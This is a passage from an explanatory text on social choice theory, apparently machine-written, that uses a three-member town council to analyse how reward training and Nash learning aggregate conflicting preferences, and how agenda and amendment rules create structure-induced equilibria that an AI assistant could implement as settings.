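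With *m* options, the best possible total is at most about √(*m* log *m*) times what this mechanism achieves on average, up to a constant factor. On the council, it would choose L, R and T with probability of about 22% each, M with 17% and last year's budget (S) with 15%. The 15% chance of choosing S would be hard to defend to three members who all prefer M to S.

### How reward training combines preferences

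Developers of language models already merge many people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and the developers train the assistant to produce responses with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats disagreement as noise around an opinion that everyone shares. If the annotators really disagree, the training amounts to a voting rule that nobody has openly chosen.

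Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response *a* to response *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most likely. It does this by minimizing the following quantity, summed over all the comparisons:

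log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

If there are unlimited comparisons and each response can have any score, the reward model ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, so each response's predicted win rate against a random rival equals its actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so responses that win more often must have higher scores. A response's average win rate is its Borda count on a different scale. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

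If the three council members were the annotators and the five budgets the responses, the best-fitting scores would be 0 for L, R and T, −0.28 for M and −1.17 for S. These scores rank the budgets in the same order as their Borda points. The model would therefore predict an even split between L and R, although the council divides 2 to 1. It would also give M a 71% chance of being preferred to S, although all three members prefer M.

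In the last stage of training, developers usually penalize the assistant for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In the ideal case, each response then has a probability proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by an exponential function of its score. Because L, R and T have tied scores, their relative probabilities would stay as they were before anyone consulted the council.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. If every member valued M at 5 instead of 6, their rankings and their answers to every comparison would be the same, but M's total would fall to 15 and would no longer be the highest. Halpern and colleagues describe ways to recover some of this information, such as asking each annotator for more than one comparison or timing their answers.

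Real reward models can't score each response independently, because one set of parameters has to produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that if the score must be a linear function of a response's features, training can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. A reward model of this kind could conceivably put S above M.

### Majority cycles and reward scores

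One might expect a reward model, at a minimum, to give a higher score to whichever of two responses the majority prefers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if there are no ties, a model can do this for every pair exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. The council's preferences form a cycle, so L would have to score higher than R, R higher than T, and T higher than L, which is impossible. Without a cycle, one can rank the responses from most to least preferred and assign scores in that order.

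Liu and colleagues also ask how likely cycles are. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and about 6% of all possible mixes of those rankings produce a cycle. If three people each pick one of the six rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. This remains true if some responses are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits.

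These results assume that people's rankings are drawn independently from the same distribution. Real opinions are more structured, and Barbaro and Kurella's election surveys contained almost no cycles. A cycle in a long list of responses may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so there is still a Condorcet winner. In their model, though, the probability of a Condorcet winner also falls as the list grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* for three annotators and *n* responses.

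Reward training can pass over a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give the example of five people choosing a color. Three rank blue first, red second and green third, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Blue is the first choice of a majority, but red has the higher Borda count, by 7 to 6.

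Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048 simulated comparisons for each set of preferences. After standard reward training, the model almost always answered red. When they removed green from the options, which changed nobody's view of red and blue, it almost always answered blue. When the preferences formed a cycle like the council's, the trained model settled on a single color, green, although nothing in the preferences favored it.

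### Near-copies of an option

An assistant that drafts options can change a Borda result by adding a near-copy of one. Suppose it adds a second library budget, L2, almost the same as L, and every member ranks L2 just below L. With six options, a first-place ranking earns five points.

| Budget | Points with five options | Points with L2 added |
|---|---|---|
| L | 7 | 10 |
| T | 7 | 9 |
| R | 7 | 8 |
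| L2 | – | 7 |
| M | 6 | 7 |
| S | 3 | 4 |

Adding L2 turns the three-way tie into a clear win for the library, because each budget gains a point for every member who ranks it above L2. L gains a point from all three members, T from two and R from one. Adding a second tax-cut budget instead would have made the tax cut win.

Voting theorists call near-copies of an option clones. Clones can hurt the option they resemble. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, its supporters split equally between them, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices. Few people would list a restaurant that way, but a language model easily produces many versions of the same answer, and the number of versions in the training data can affect the reward scores.

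Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Two near-copies then share roughly the weight one would have had alone. The method depends on a measure of distance between responses, so somebody has to decide whether a library with a smaller car park counts as a new proposal or the old one. Its guarantee also assumes that people are almost evenly split between two nearly identical responses. Ana, Ben and Chloe all prefer L to L2, however slightly, so the correction would reduce L's lead without removing it.

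### Choosing by lottery

A cycle is only a problem for a method that must name one winner. A maximal lottery assigns a probability to each option instead. To find it, one treats the majority margins as the payoffs in a game between two players, who each pick a budget. On the council, the row player's payoffs are these:

| | L | R | T | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
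| R | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| T | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| M | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| S | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

A player who always picks L loses to one who always picks T. But a player who picks L, R and T with probability one third each averages 0 against L, R or T, and +1 against M or S. No budget or mixture of budgets beats this lottery on average, so it is the maximal lottery. If there were a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery would choose it every time.

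Unequal majority margins give the options unequal probabilities. Suppose a council of seven is choosing among budgets L, R and T. Three members rank them in that order, three prefer R to T to L, and one prefers T to L to R. L beats R by 4 to 3, R beats T by 6 to 1, and T beats L by 4 to 3. The maximal lottery gives L a probability of 5/7, and R and T 1/7 each. The Borda count would instead choose R, which six of the seven members rank first or second. The lottery favors L because T, the only budget that beats L, loses heavily to R.

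Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. The developers train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, without turning the preferences into scores. They then train the assistant to produce responses that people would prefer to those of any competing model, often using earlier versions of the assistant as the competitor. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the goal of this procedure is the maximal lottery. In their experiment, a method of this type chose blue whether or not green was an option. When preferences were cyclic, it gave each color about a third of the time.

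Halpern and colleagues report a welfare guarantee for Nash learning in terms of distortion, the ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. Let η measure how reliably annotators choose the response they value more. When η is large, the distortion of reward training is at least about η and may be as large as a multiple of η². The distortion of Nash learning is at most about η/2, and no method that uses a single comparison from each annotator can guarantee a lower distortion.

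The guarantee therefore weakens as people become more reliable. Councillors who always vote for the budget they prefer correspond to an infinite η, for which there is no guarantee. In this example, all three members lose slightly, because the lottery is worth an average of 5.67 to each of them and M is worth 6. All three therefore prefer M to the lottery, so the maximal lottery violates Harsanyi's unanimity requirement, even though a majority prefers each budget it might draw to M.

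A lottery does not stop members from misreporting either. If Ana claims to like roads best and the library second, R beats every other budget and the lottery chooses it with certainty. She gets 7 instead of an average of 5.67. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove that neither reward training nor Nash learning sets a limit, based on a group's size, on how much influence the group can gain by misreporting. They also object that, with two options, both methods switch completely from one to the other when support for the second passes half. That is a fair criticism of an assistant that is supposed to reflect a whole population, but a council that decides by majority has already accepted such switches.

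It is harder to say whether a board could act on a die roll at all. A lottery over a chatbot's answers lets different views appear in proportion because the chatbot answers the same question many times, but a council adopts only one budget a year. Its members have to defend that budget to residents, and a random draw is a poor reason to close a library project. The draw also doesn't settle the members' disagreement, because if it produces L, Ben and Chloe still prefer T and have the votes to adopt it. The council would have to bind itself to the result beforehand, as election laws bind candidates when they settle a tie by lot.

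The assistant could instead offer a shortlist that leaves out no option that a majority of voters prefers to everything on the list. In *A Few Good Choices*, Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025) prove that five options are always enough for such a list, however many voters and options there are. Some elections need at least three.

On the council, any two of L, R and T form such a set. If the shortlist is L and R, for example, only Chloe prefers T to both. But the council still has to choose from the shortlist, and each of the three pairs has a different winner. An assistant that picks the shortlist therefore has the same power as a chair who picks the agenda.

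### Members who differ in patience

Many decisions have effects over several years, and members may disagree about how much the later years matter. Economists usually describe patience with a discount factor. With a factor of 2/3, a dollar next year is worth two thirds of a dollar now, and a dollar the year after is worth four ninths.

The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that when people have different discount factors, any way of merging their preferences that respects unanimous agreement leads to inconsistency, unless one person dictates the result. The group will sometimes make a plan and later reject it, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

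*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate it once, which costs each of them $1 million that year and raises their earnings to $6 million a year from then on. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the discounted value of different plans in millions of dollars.

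| When they renovate | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to renovate the hotel now and Bob wants never to renovate it, but the total is highest if they wait two years. Suppose their assistant adopts that plan and recalculates at the end of the second year. The hotel, the costs and the owners' patience are the same as at the start, so waiting another two years again gives the highest total. An assistant that always acts on its latest calculation will therefore never renovate, and the total will be 13.5 instead of 14.11.

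The assistant can avoid this by keeping to its first plan and keeping track of how many years have passed. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a plan of this kind can always achieve the highest total, and that a computer can find it efficiently unless two discount factors are extremely close. Finding the best plan that ignores how much time has passed is much harder (NP-hard).

Keeping to the plan has a political drawback, however. Bob's weight relative to Alice's halves every year, because his discount factor is half of hers. In the long run, the most patient member's preferences determine the plan, and the others' preferences only break ties. On a council, an election may also replace Ana with someone who never agreed to the plan.

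### Members with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about how likely each outcome is. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell showed in 2017 that fixed weights generally don't work for an agent serving people whose beliefs differ. If no other policy would look better to all of them at the start, the agent's policy generally has to raise or lower each person's weight according to how well their beliefs predict what the agent observes.

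Suppose Ana and Ben, leaving Chloe aside, must choose between the library and roads, and are waiting to hear about a state grant that doesn't affect the value of either project. Ana thinks the grant has an 80% chance of coming through, and Ben thinks it has a 20% chance. They could flip a coin, which is worth an average of 8.5 to Ana and 5 to Ben. Or they could build the library if the grant arrives and repair the roads if it doesn't. Ana expects 9.4 from this second policy and Ben expects 8, given their own beliefs about the grant, so both prefer it to the coin.

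Now suppose the grant arrives. With equal weights, roads would score 17 and the library 10, so an assistant that kept the weights equal would break the agreement. Critch and Russell's rule multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to what happened, so Ana counts four times as much as Ben. The library then scores 40 and roads 38, so the assistant builds the library.

The two members have in effect bet their influence over the assistant, and each accepted the bet only because they thought the other was wrong. If the assistant keeps using the new weights for later decisions, a run of bad forecasts could leave Ben with almost no say. That may be acceptable in a contract between two companies, but it conflicts with the basic rule of a council, which gives each member one vote however poor their predictions have been.

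### Whether to merge preferences at all

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who combine people's feedback are already making collective choices, and should use social choice theory to make those choices openly. One of their proposals is to have a small jury rank the responses to each prompt, then combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training the reward model on them. Another is to predict how a representative group would judge several possible responses and have the system give the one that wins a simulated vote. They expect such methods to be fairer, to miss fewer important considerations and to win wider acceptance.

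The theory shows that a rule has to be chosen, but it doesn't establish which rule is right. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods produce three different winners. Somebody has to pick one of these methods for a general-purpose chatbot. But a council already has a voting rule, which it can change by its own procedures, and an assistant that substituted a better one would exceed its instructions.

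Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think researchers often add up preferences without asking what kind of preference they have collected. If Ana's 10 for the library reflects how much she would enjoy using it, and Ben's 10 for roads reflects his judgment of what is best for the town, their sum has no clear meaning. The right way to combine people's answers may also depend on the subject. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but there is a case for giving the copyright holders a veto.

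They expect people to agree more easily on their alternative, negotiated standards for an AI system's conduct, than on a ranking of every outcome. This seems plausible for a council. Ana, Ben and Chloe could probably agree that the assistant must not spend money without a resolution, or that it must show every member's proposal to the others. But neither standard settles what to do with the town's spare money.

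Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make two suggestions for cases where people can't agree. Each person can use a separate AI system if the decision has little effect on others, but this doesn't work for the council because the town needs a single budget. The assistant could also act on what the members would have agreed to if they had bargained. The natural candidate is then M, because it is the only budget that all three members prefer to the fallback. But the members haven't made that bargain, and under the council's rules any two of them can pass a budget without the third, so each pair could pass another budget that it prefers to M.

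## Restricting which proposals can come to a vote

Any two council members can replace the mixed package (M), but only if someone first brings another budget to a vote. Legislatures have many rules about who may do this and when, and these rules can keep a decision in place even when a majority would prefer something else.

In 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked, "Why so much stability?" Voting theory predicted endless cycles, yet legislatures passed laws and mostly left them alone. Tullock thought members achieved this by trading votes. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast disagreed, because a member who promises to support the library next month in return for votes on roads today can break the promise, and no court will enforce it. A rule applies to everyone and doesn't need a new bargain each time. Shepsle and Weingast concluded that legislatures are stable because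 their rules keep some proposals that would win from reaching a vote. Such rules can stop the council's votes from cycling even if its preferences still do.

### Structure-induced equilibrium

Shepsle and Weingast call an outcome that the rules hold in place a structure-induced equilibrium. The definition compares three sets of budgets for each budget *x*:

- W(x), the win set, contains every budget that a majority prefers to x.
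- Gᵢ(x) contains the budgets that the rules allow i, a member or a committee, to propose when x is on the table.
- Pᵢ(x) contains the budgets in Gᵢ(x) that i prefers to x.

The budget x is a structure-induced equilibrium if, for every i, the last set and the win set have nothing in common:

Pᵢ(x) ∩ W(x) = ∅

In other words, anyone who could propose a winning replacement for x would rather keep x.

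If any member may propose any budget, only an unbeaten budget can be an equilibrium, and the council has none. A budget that beats another has at least two supporters on the council, and any of them could propose it. If nobody may propose anything, every budget is an equilibrium, even a bad one such as last year's (S), which all three members like less than M.

A group may also never reach its equilibrium. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) gives an example with four voters and five options. Four of the options form a cycle, and the fifth ties with each of them. The fifth option is an equilibrium because nothing beats it, but the group ends up with it only if it starts there, since it can't win a vote against any of the others.

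### What each rule leaves possible

The simplest restriction is a sole convener, the only person who may make proposals. The other members can still vote them down. If Ana is the council's convener, the definition gives these results:

| Budget on the table | Budgets that beat it | Budgets Ana prefers to it | In both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | T | none | none |
| R | L | L | L |
| T | R | L, R, M, S | R |
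| M | L, R, T | L, R | L, R |
| S | L, R, T, M | L, R, M | L, R, M |

The library budget (L) is the only equilibrium. If Ben were the convener, the only equilibrium would be roads (R), and if Chloe were, it would be the tax cut (T). The members' rankings and the majority rule are the same in all three cases.

Many legislatures hold a final vote between the amended bill and the existing law, so the result is either the existing law or something that beats it. This rules out very little among the five budgets, but it matters more in the spatial example, where three votes led from $50,000 on each project to $20,000 on each. If the starting budget were voted on last, it would defeat that result and the one before it, which gave $20,000 to the library and $65,000 to roads. Of the three proposals, only $65,000 on each project could beat the starting budget.

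A committee gains influence if its bill enters the voting second to last. The amendments first compete with one another, then the winner faces the committee's bill, and the winner of that vote faces the fallback. An amendment can succeed only if it beats both the bill and the fallback. If the committee's bill is L, only T can beat both, so the council will adopt L or T. If the bill is R, the council will adopt R or L. A committee that prefers M gains little by submitting it, because L, R and T all beat M.

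Legislatures also limit amendments directly. Under an open rule, members may amend a proposal before the final vote. Under a closed rule, they must take it or leave it as it stands. Suppose Ana introduces L:

| Amendments the rule permits | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | L beats S, 2 to 1 | L |
| T only | T beats L, then T beats S, 2 to 1 each time | T |
| R only | L beats R, then L beats S, 2 to 1 each time | L |

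Members who look ahead would vote the same way, because L, R and T would each beat S in the final vote. Permitting R adds a vote without changing the outcome, so a rule can look more open than a closed rule and still protect the same bill.

Somebody has to choose the rule. In the US House of Representatives, the Committee on Rules can propose a special procedure for a bill, which takes effect if a majority of the House approves it. Suppose Ben alone has this power on the council, and can also keep a bill from coming to a vote. Ana's bill is L, which Ben values at 0. He lets it through with T as the only permitted amendment, because the result is then T, which he values at 7, while holding the bill back would leave him with S, which he values at 4.

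A gatekeeper can also block an improvement that everyone wants. Suppose a member introduces M, and Ben can't stop Ana from offering L as an amendment. L would beat M and then S, leaving Ben with nothing. So he blocks the vote on M, and the council ends up with S.

A ban on small changes can produce stability too. In the spatial example, every budget that beats $50,000 on each project is less than $28,300 away in a straight line on the graph. If every amendment had to move the budget at least that far, the starting budget would be an equilibrium, even if all three members could propose any larger change. A ban on large changes wouldn't produce this stability, because members could still replace one budget with another nearby. But a ban on small changes would also prevent the council from making a minor correction that all three members wanted.

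### A take-it-or-leave-it proposal

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, developed the standard model of a proposer under a closed rule. A school board or public agency proposes a level of spending, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback level set by law takes effect.

Suppose spending can be anything from 0 to 10, and voters prefer amounts closer to their own ideal. The median voter's ideal is 5, the fallback is 2, and the proposer wants 10. The median voter likes 8 as much as 2, because both are 3 away from 5. Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters vote yes, and everyone with an ideal above 5 prefers 8 to 2, so a proposal of 8 passes. A majority prefers 5 to 8, but only the proposer can put an amount to a vote.

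| Fallback | Final spending |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 |

The worse the fallback is for voters, the more the proposer can obtain. Once the fallback reaches the median voter's ideal, the proposer can't get any increase. Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that most voters may be better off if an agency can raise some tax without their approval, because the agency can then no longer threaten them with no service at all.

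Oregon's school districts provided a test. Local boards had to ask voters to approve any budget above a legal limit, which the state calculated from each district's 1916 spending. If voters refused, the district fell back to that limit, which was often very low or zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" made the fallback at least as high as the previous year's spending. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find that this sharply reduced the boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

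The model assumes that voters know what the proposal contains. Lupia (1992) identifies conditions under which even slight uncertainty leaves voters to choose between the fallback and the proposer's favorite policy, which are 2 and 10 in the example. A councillor who has not had time to read a long budget paper could be in a similar position.

The model also assumes a single vote. A good fallback protects the council less if an assistant can keep sending it new drafts, as the setter in Ali and colleagues' study can.

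### Experiments with a closed rule

Mark Isaac and Charles Plott first tested the closed rule in 1978, with committees of three people choosing among ten options. The core predicted the committees' decisions better than rival theories did. But some people also thought the core option was fair, so it was unclear whether the rule or a sense of fairness had produced the result.

In *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, Kormendi and Plott (1980) had committees of five choose any point on a two-dimensional map. The members were MBA students at the University of Chicago, who competed for points toward their course grade. Each student's score depended on how well they did compared with students in the same position on other committees, so nobody could improve their score just by making a fellow committee member do worse.

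In some committees, anyone could propose amendments, and the core was member 2's ideal point, at (39, 68). In the others, only a convener could make proposals, and any decision needed both a majority and the convener's consent. The core was then the whole line between member 2's ideal point and the convener's. The convener was either member 3, whose ideal point was (62, 109), or member 4, whose ideal point was much further away at (165, 32). If a committee reached no decision, the result was (−200, −200), which was terrible for everyone.

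| Who could make proposals | Committees in the results | Average distance from the core |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 7 | 2.2 |
| Member 3 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Member 4 | 8 | 5.1 |

When member 4 was the convener, the decisions were on average about 50 units from member 2's ideal point, the predicted outcome (the core) for an open committee. The closed rule changed the results substantially in the direction that theory predicted. However, the study was small, and no experimenter attended the meetings. One committee adopted a point without its convener's vote. Kormendi and Plott suspect that its members misunderstood the rule or the convener gave up the power.

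The conveners did much less well than a proposer would in Romer and Rosenthal's model. All five members would have been far better off at member 4's ideal point than at the fallback, so a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of that point should have passed. That point was 131 units from member 2's ideal point, but the committees moved only about 50 units. A likely reason is that the convener could replace a failed proposal, so the members could hold out for a better one. The core correctly predicted that decisions would fall near the line, but it did not predict where on the line.

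### Settings for an assistant

A council that uses an AI assistant to manage its votes could turn each of these rules into a setting.

| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Sole convener | Only one named member may add an option |
| Fallback voted on last | The assistant always schedules a final vote against S |
| Committee bill voted on second to last | The other options compete before the committee's draft enters |
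| Rules committee | A named member approves each item and chooses the permitted amendments |
| Closed rule | Nobody may change or add to a draft once it is on the ballot |
| Ban on small changes | The assistant rejects amendments below a fixed size |

The council has to decide who may add an option. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents with different owners make joint decisions. Any agent that does ordinary work may make a proposal if it has at least five sponsors. Separate "clerk" agents run the discussion and turn the result into code, but they can't make laws or vote. That division of roles would also be sensible for the council's assistant. A sponsorship rule would do little, though, because two sponsors are a majority of the three-member council, and a proposal with that much support would usually have the votes to beat S.

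The agents in *AgentCity* rank all the proposals, and the one that wins the most pairwise contests is adopted. Ties go to the proposal whose worst defeat is narrowest. This avoids an agenda, but on the council it would still leave L, R and T tied. After the vote, software checks the winning proposal against fixed limits, such as the available budget. Because humans set the limits in advance, no member can use the check to hold back a particular proposal, the way Ben held back M.

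Members could also choose between proposing and voting. *Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025) describes a procedure in which anyone who makes a proposal gives up their vote. A lone proposal takes effect automatically. If there are several, two are drawn at random, and the members who made no proposal vote on those two. When an odd number of members disagree along a single dimension, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member makes a proposal, and they propose the outcome they most prefer.

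With an even number of voters, more extreme proposals can win. Gersbach gives an example of four people whose ideal positions are −4, −3, 3 and 4. The people at −4 and 4 propose their own ideals, and a coin toss decides between them. To prevent this, Gersbach suggests adding an artificial voter with a randomly chosen ideal and holding further votes until one proposal is left.

The procedure works less well when there is no median. If Ana alone proposed L, Chloe could propose T, and Ben, the only voter left, would choose T. The same move would work against Ben or Chloe if either were the only proposer.

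The list's closing time also matters. Suppose L and S are the only options on the list, and Chloe adds T a minute before the deadline. T wins because Ben has no time to add R, which would have beaten it. The assistant could prevent this by collecting the proposals privately and publishing them all at once, but it would still need a fair way to order the votes.

The council must also decide whether the assistant may draft options itself. *Agora* (2026) notes that researchers have considered AI systems for many parts of group decisions, from helping set agendas to writing consensus statements. *Habermolt* (2026), which studies AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf, compares several ways of producing the options. In one, the system writes the candidate statements. In another, each person's agent reads the statements so far and adds one based on that person's opinion, not on the center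 of the group. If the council used this second method, the members' agents would probably submit L, R and T, and none would submit M. Taking turns also gives the last agent an advantage, because it can read all the competing statements before writing its own.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes experiments in which one AI system drafts a policy and revises it in response to the opinions of a group of representatives. The drafting system is in effect the convener. Its instructions require it to make real changes in each revision, usually by moving at least one priority by ten percentage points or more, unless the current policy is clearly favored. This resembles a ban on small changes but can have the opposite effect. Under such a ban, legislators can still keep the current policy by rejecting every large change, but a drafter that must normally make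 a large change has to move away from the current policy even when a smaller change would be better.

An assistant that drafts only at a member's request adds no new proposer to the council, though it makes proposals easier to produce. If it may also draft on its own initiative, the council could limit it to options that every member prefers to the fallback. The assistant would need to know the members' rankings to apply this limit. M is the only budget that qualifies. M doesn't beat L, R or T, so adding M couldn't overturn any of those budgets once adopted, but it could replace S. M would survive only under a closed rule.

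### How easily an equilibrium disappears

Shepsle and Weingast's definition doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. The best-known proofs that one does apply to particular rules, such as voting on one dimension at a time. In 1992 the political scientist Douglas Dion published counterexamples showing that modest changes in their assumptions can leave a legislature with no equilibrium.

In the council example, L is stable when Ana is the sole convener. If Chloe may also make proposals, she can replace L with T, which she and Ben prefer. Ana can then replace T with R, and R with L. No budget is an equilibrium, and the same is true if any other pair of members can propose freely. Giving a second member the right to propose, perhaps to cover for Ana's absence, would therefore bring back the whole cycle.

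Other rules are more reliable. In *The Existence of Institutional Equilibria and the Possibility of Manipulation*, Fain proves that, in several types of institution, an equilibrium always exists when committee chairs can require the outcome to lie on a line they choose through the status quo. A line helps because majorities are much less likely to cycle on a single scale. Weingast, in *Shepsle and Weingast Corpus, Including Three Unpublished Papers from 1980-1981*, writes that the existence of structure-induced equilibria was once in doubt, "though no longer so". That is true of the cases theorists have proved, but Dion's counterexamples mean that a council can't assume its own combination of settings is one of them.

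For a short list of options, the assistant could check by filling in a table like the one for Ana for every member who can make proposals. But it would need honest rankings, and the answer might change with next year's budget.

### Fights over the rules

A more basic objection is that members also choose the rules. Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, writes that "rules or institutions are just more alternatives in the policy space". He calls institutions "congealed tastes" and argues that they last longer than ordinary decisions but are not permanent. People who keep losing under one set of rules will try to change it.

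Suppose the council votes on who should be its convener. Everyone can see that Ana would get L, Ben would get R and Chloe would get T. Ana therefore beats Ben by 2 to 1, Ben beats Chloe, and Chloe beats Ana, which is the same cycle the members had when voting on budgets.

Shepsle and Weingast gave three replies. Legislatures often require more than a simple majority to change their rules. Trying to change them is risky, because those in control may punish a failed attempt. And any replacement usually has to beat an existing set of rules, which limits the possible results in the same way as putting the fallback last.

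The first reply is the strongest for the council. If a change of convener needed all three votes, Ana could keep her position. The risk of punishment is harder to judge, because two members who are confident of each other's votes have little to fear from the third. The last reply gives the council almost no protection, since every convener has a rival who would beat them. It would limit how far the council could go in one meeting, but the members could change the convener again at the next one.

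Uncertainty also helps keep rules stable. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, points out that a new rule applies to future decisions that nobody can fully foresee. US senators have often declined to make it easier to end debate, perhaps because they expected to need the existing rule themselves one day. Ben and Chloe might want to remove Ana as convener because of this year's budget, but they would hesitate if they didn't know which of them would gain next year. The council could use this uncertainty by delaying any rule change until after the next budget.

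Shepsle had earlier treated rules as fixed constraints, but by 2016 he thought they lasted only as long as enough members preferred to follow them. Members can amend a rule by an agreed procedure, suspend it for one decision, replace the whole system after a shock, or break it.

In one of his examples, from 1975, the Senate's rules required a two-thirds vote to end debate on a rule change. Senator James Pearson moved to end such a debate immediately, and the majority leader, Mike Mansfield, objected that this was against the rules. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller put the objection to the Senate, and a majority set it aside.

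In 1890, House Democrats tried to stop business by staying silent when the clerk called their names, so that there would be too few votes for a quorum. Speaker Thomas Reed had the clerk count them as present anyway. The House added the practice to its written rules about two weeks later.

These cases show that a rule can fail even when its text is clear. But many attempts to change the Senate's debate rule failed between 1949 and 1975, which suggests that rules still have some effect. Shepsle thinks that real institutions lie somewhere between the chaos of unrestricted majority rule and the stability of a structure-induced equilibrium, and that political scientists have yet to explain why. In *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, Muthoo and Shepsle (2017) ask whether rules that people can reinterpret, change and break are "too wobbly a foundation" for studying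 institutions.

The assistant could make the council's rules harder to break by refusing to schedule votes that the rules don't permit. Ruan and Zhang go further by letting only humans write the procedural rules, so the AI agents can't change them. This answers Riker's objection for the agents, but the council's disagreements are between humans. The cycle returns if any two members can change the rules at any time, and the council loses control of its own procedure if nobody can change them. The council could instead require a larger majority to amend the rules and the agreement of all three members to suspend them for a single decision.

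Whoever administers the software may also be able to change the rules without a vote. Shepsle recalls childhood baseball games in which the boy who brought the bat and ball could insist on a rule he liked, because the others couldn't play without him. A clerk or supplier who controls the assistant's settings could have the same power over the council, and might use it without the members noticing. The assistant should tell all three members whenever anyone changes the rule on who may propose a budget or the time at which the list closes.

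## Dividing authority by subject and role

A council can limit what each proposal may change as well as who may make one. Under common parliamentary rules, a member can ask to divide a question so that the body votes separately on the parts of a motion. Legislatures make such divisions permanent by assigning each subject to a committee and requiring amendments to stay on the subject of the bill. The council's five budgets don't divide in this way because each settles the library, roads and taxes together. But the members could set those budgets aside and vote separately on the amounts for roads and the library.

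Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, showed that voting on one subject at a time can produce a stable result under majority rule even when votes on whole budgets would cycle. Shepsle's arrangement has three parts: a committee system that divides the members into working groups, a jurisdictional arrangement that assigns subjects to the groups, and an amendment control rule that limits how the full body may change a group's proposals.

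### One amount at a time

Suppose Ana's ideal budget is (2, 8), meaning $20,000 for roads and $80,000 for the library. Ben's is (8, 6) and Chloe's is (5, 1). These figures differ from those in the earlier spatial example, but each member again prefers whichever of two budgets is closer to their ideal.

The median amount for roads is 5. Ana and Chloe would vote against spending more, and Ben and Chloe would vote against spending less. The median for the library is 6. Ben and Chloe would vote against spending more, and Ana and Ben would vote against spending less. If each proposal may change only one amount, no change to this budget can pass. The council will also reach it from any starting point, whether it votes on roads or the library first.

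A proposal that changed both amounts could still win. The table gives each member's distance from their ideal.

| Budget (roads, library) | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Vote against (5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6) | 3.61 | 3.00 | 5.00 | – |
| (4, 5.5) | 3.20 | 4.03 | 4.61 | passes with Ana and Chloe |
| (4, 6) | 2.83 | 4.00 | 5.10 | fails, only Ana in favor |
| (5, 5.5) | 3.91 | 3.04 | 4.50 | fails, only Chloe in favor |

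Ana and Chloe both prefer (4, 5.5) to (5, 6), but neither half of that change has a majority on its own. The budget (5, 6) is a structure-induced equilibrium because the rules exclude the proposals that would beat it.

The result depends on several assumptions. Each member's preferences on each subject must be single-peaked, meaning that the member likes an amount less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. That favorite must not depend on what the council spends on the other subject. The council must have an odd number of voters or a rule for breaking ties. Members must vote according to their preferences on each subject, without trading votes, and anyone who wants a change within a subject must be able to get it to a vote.

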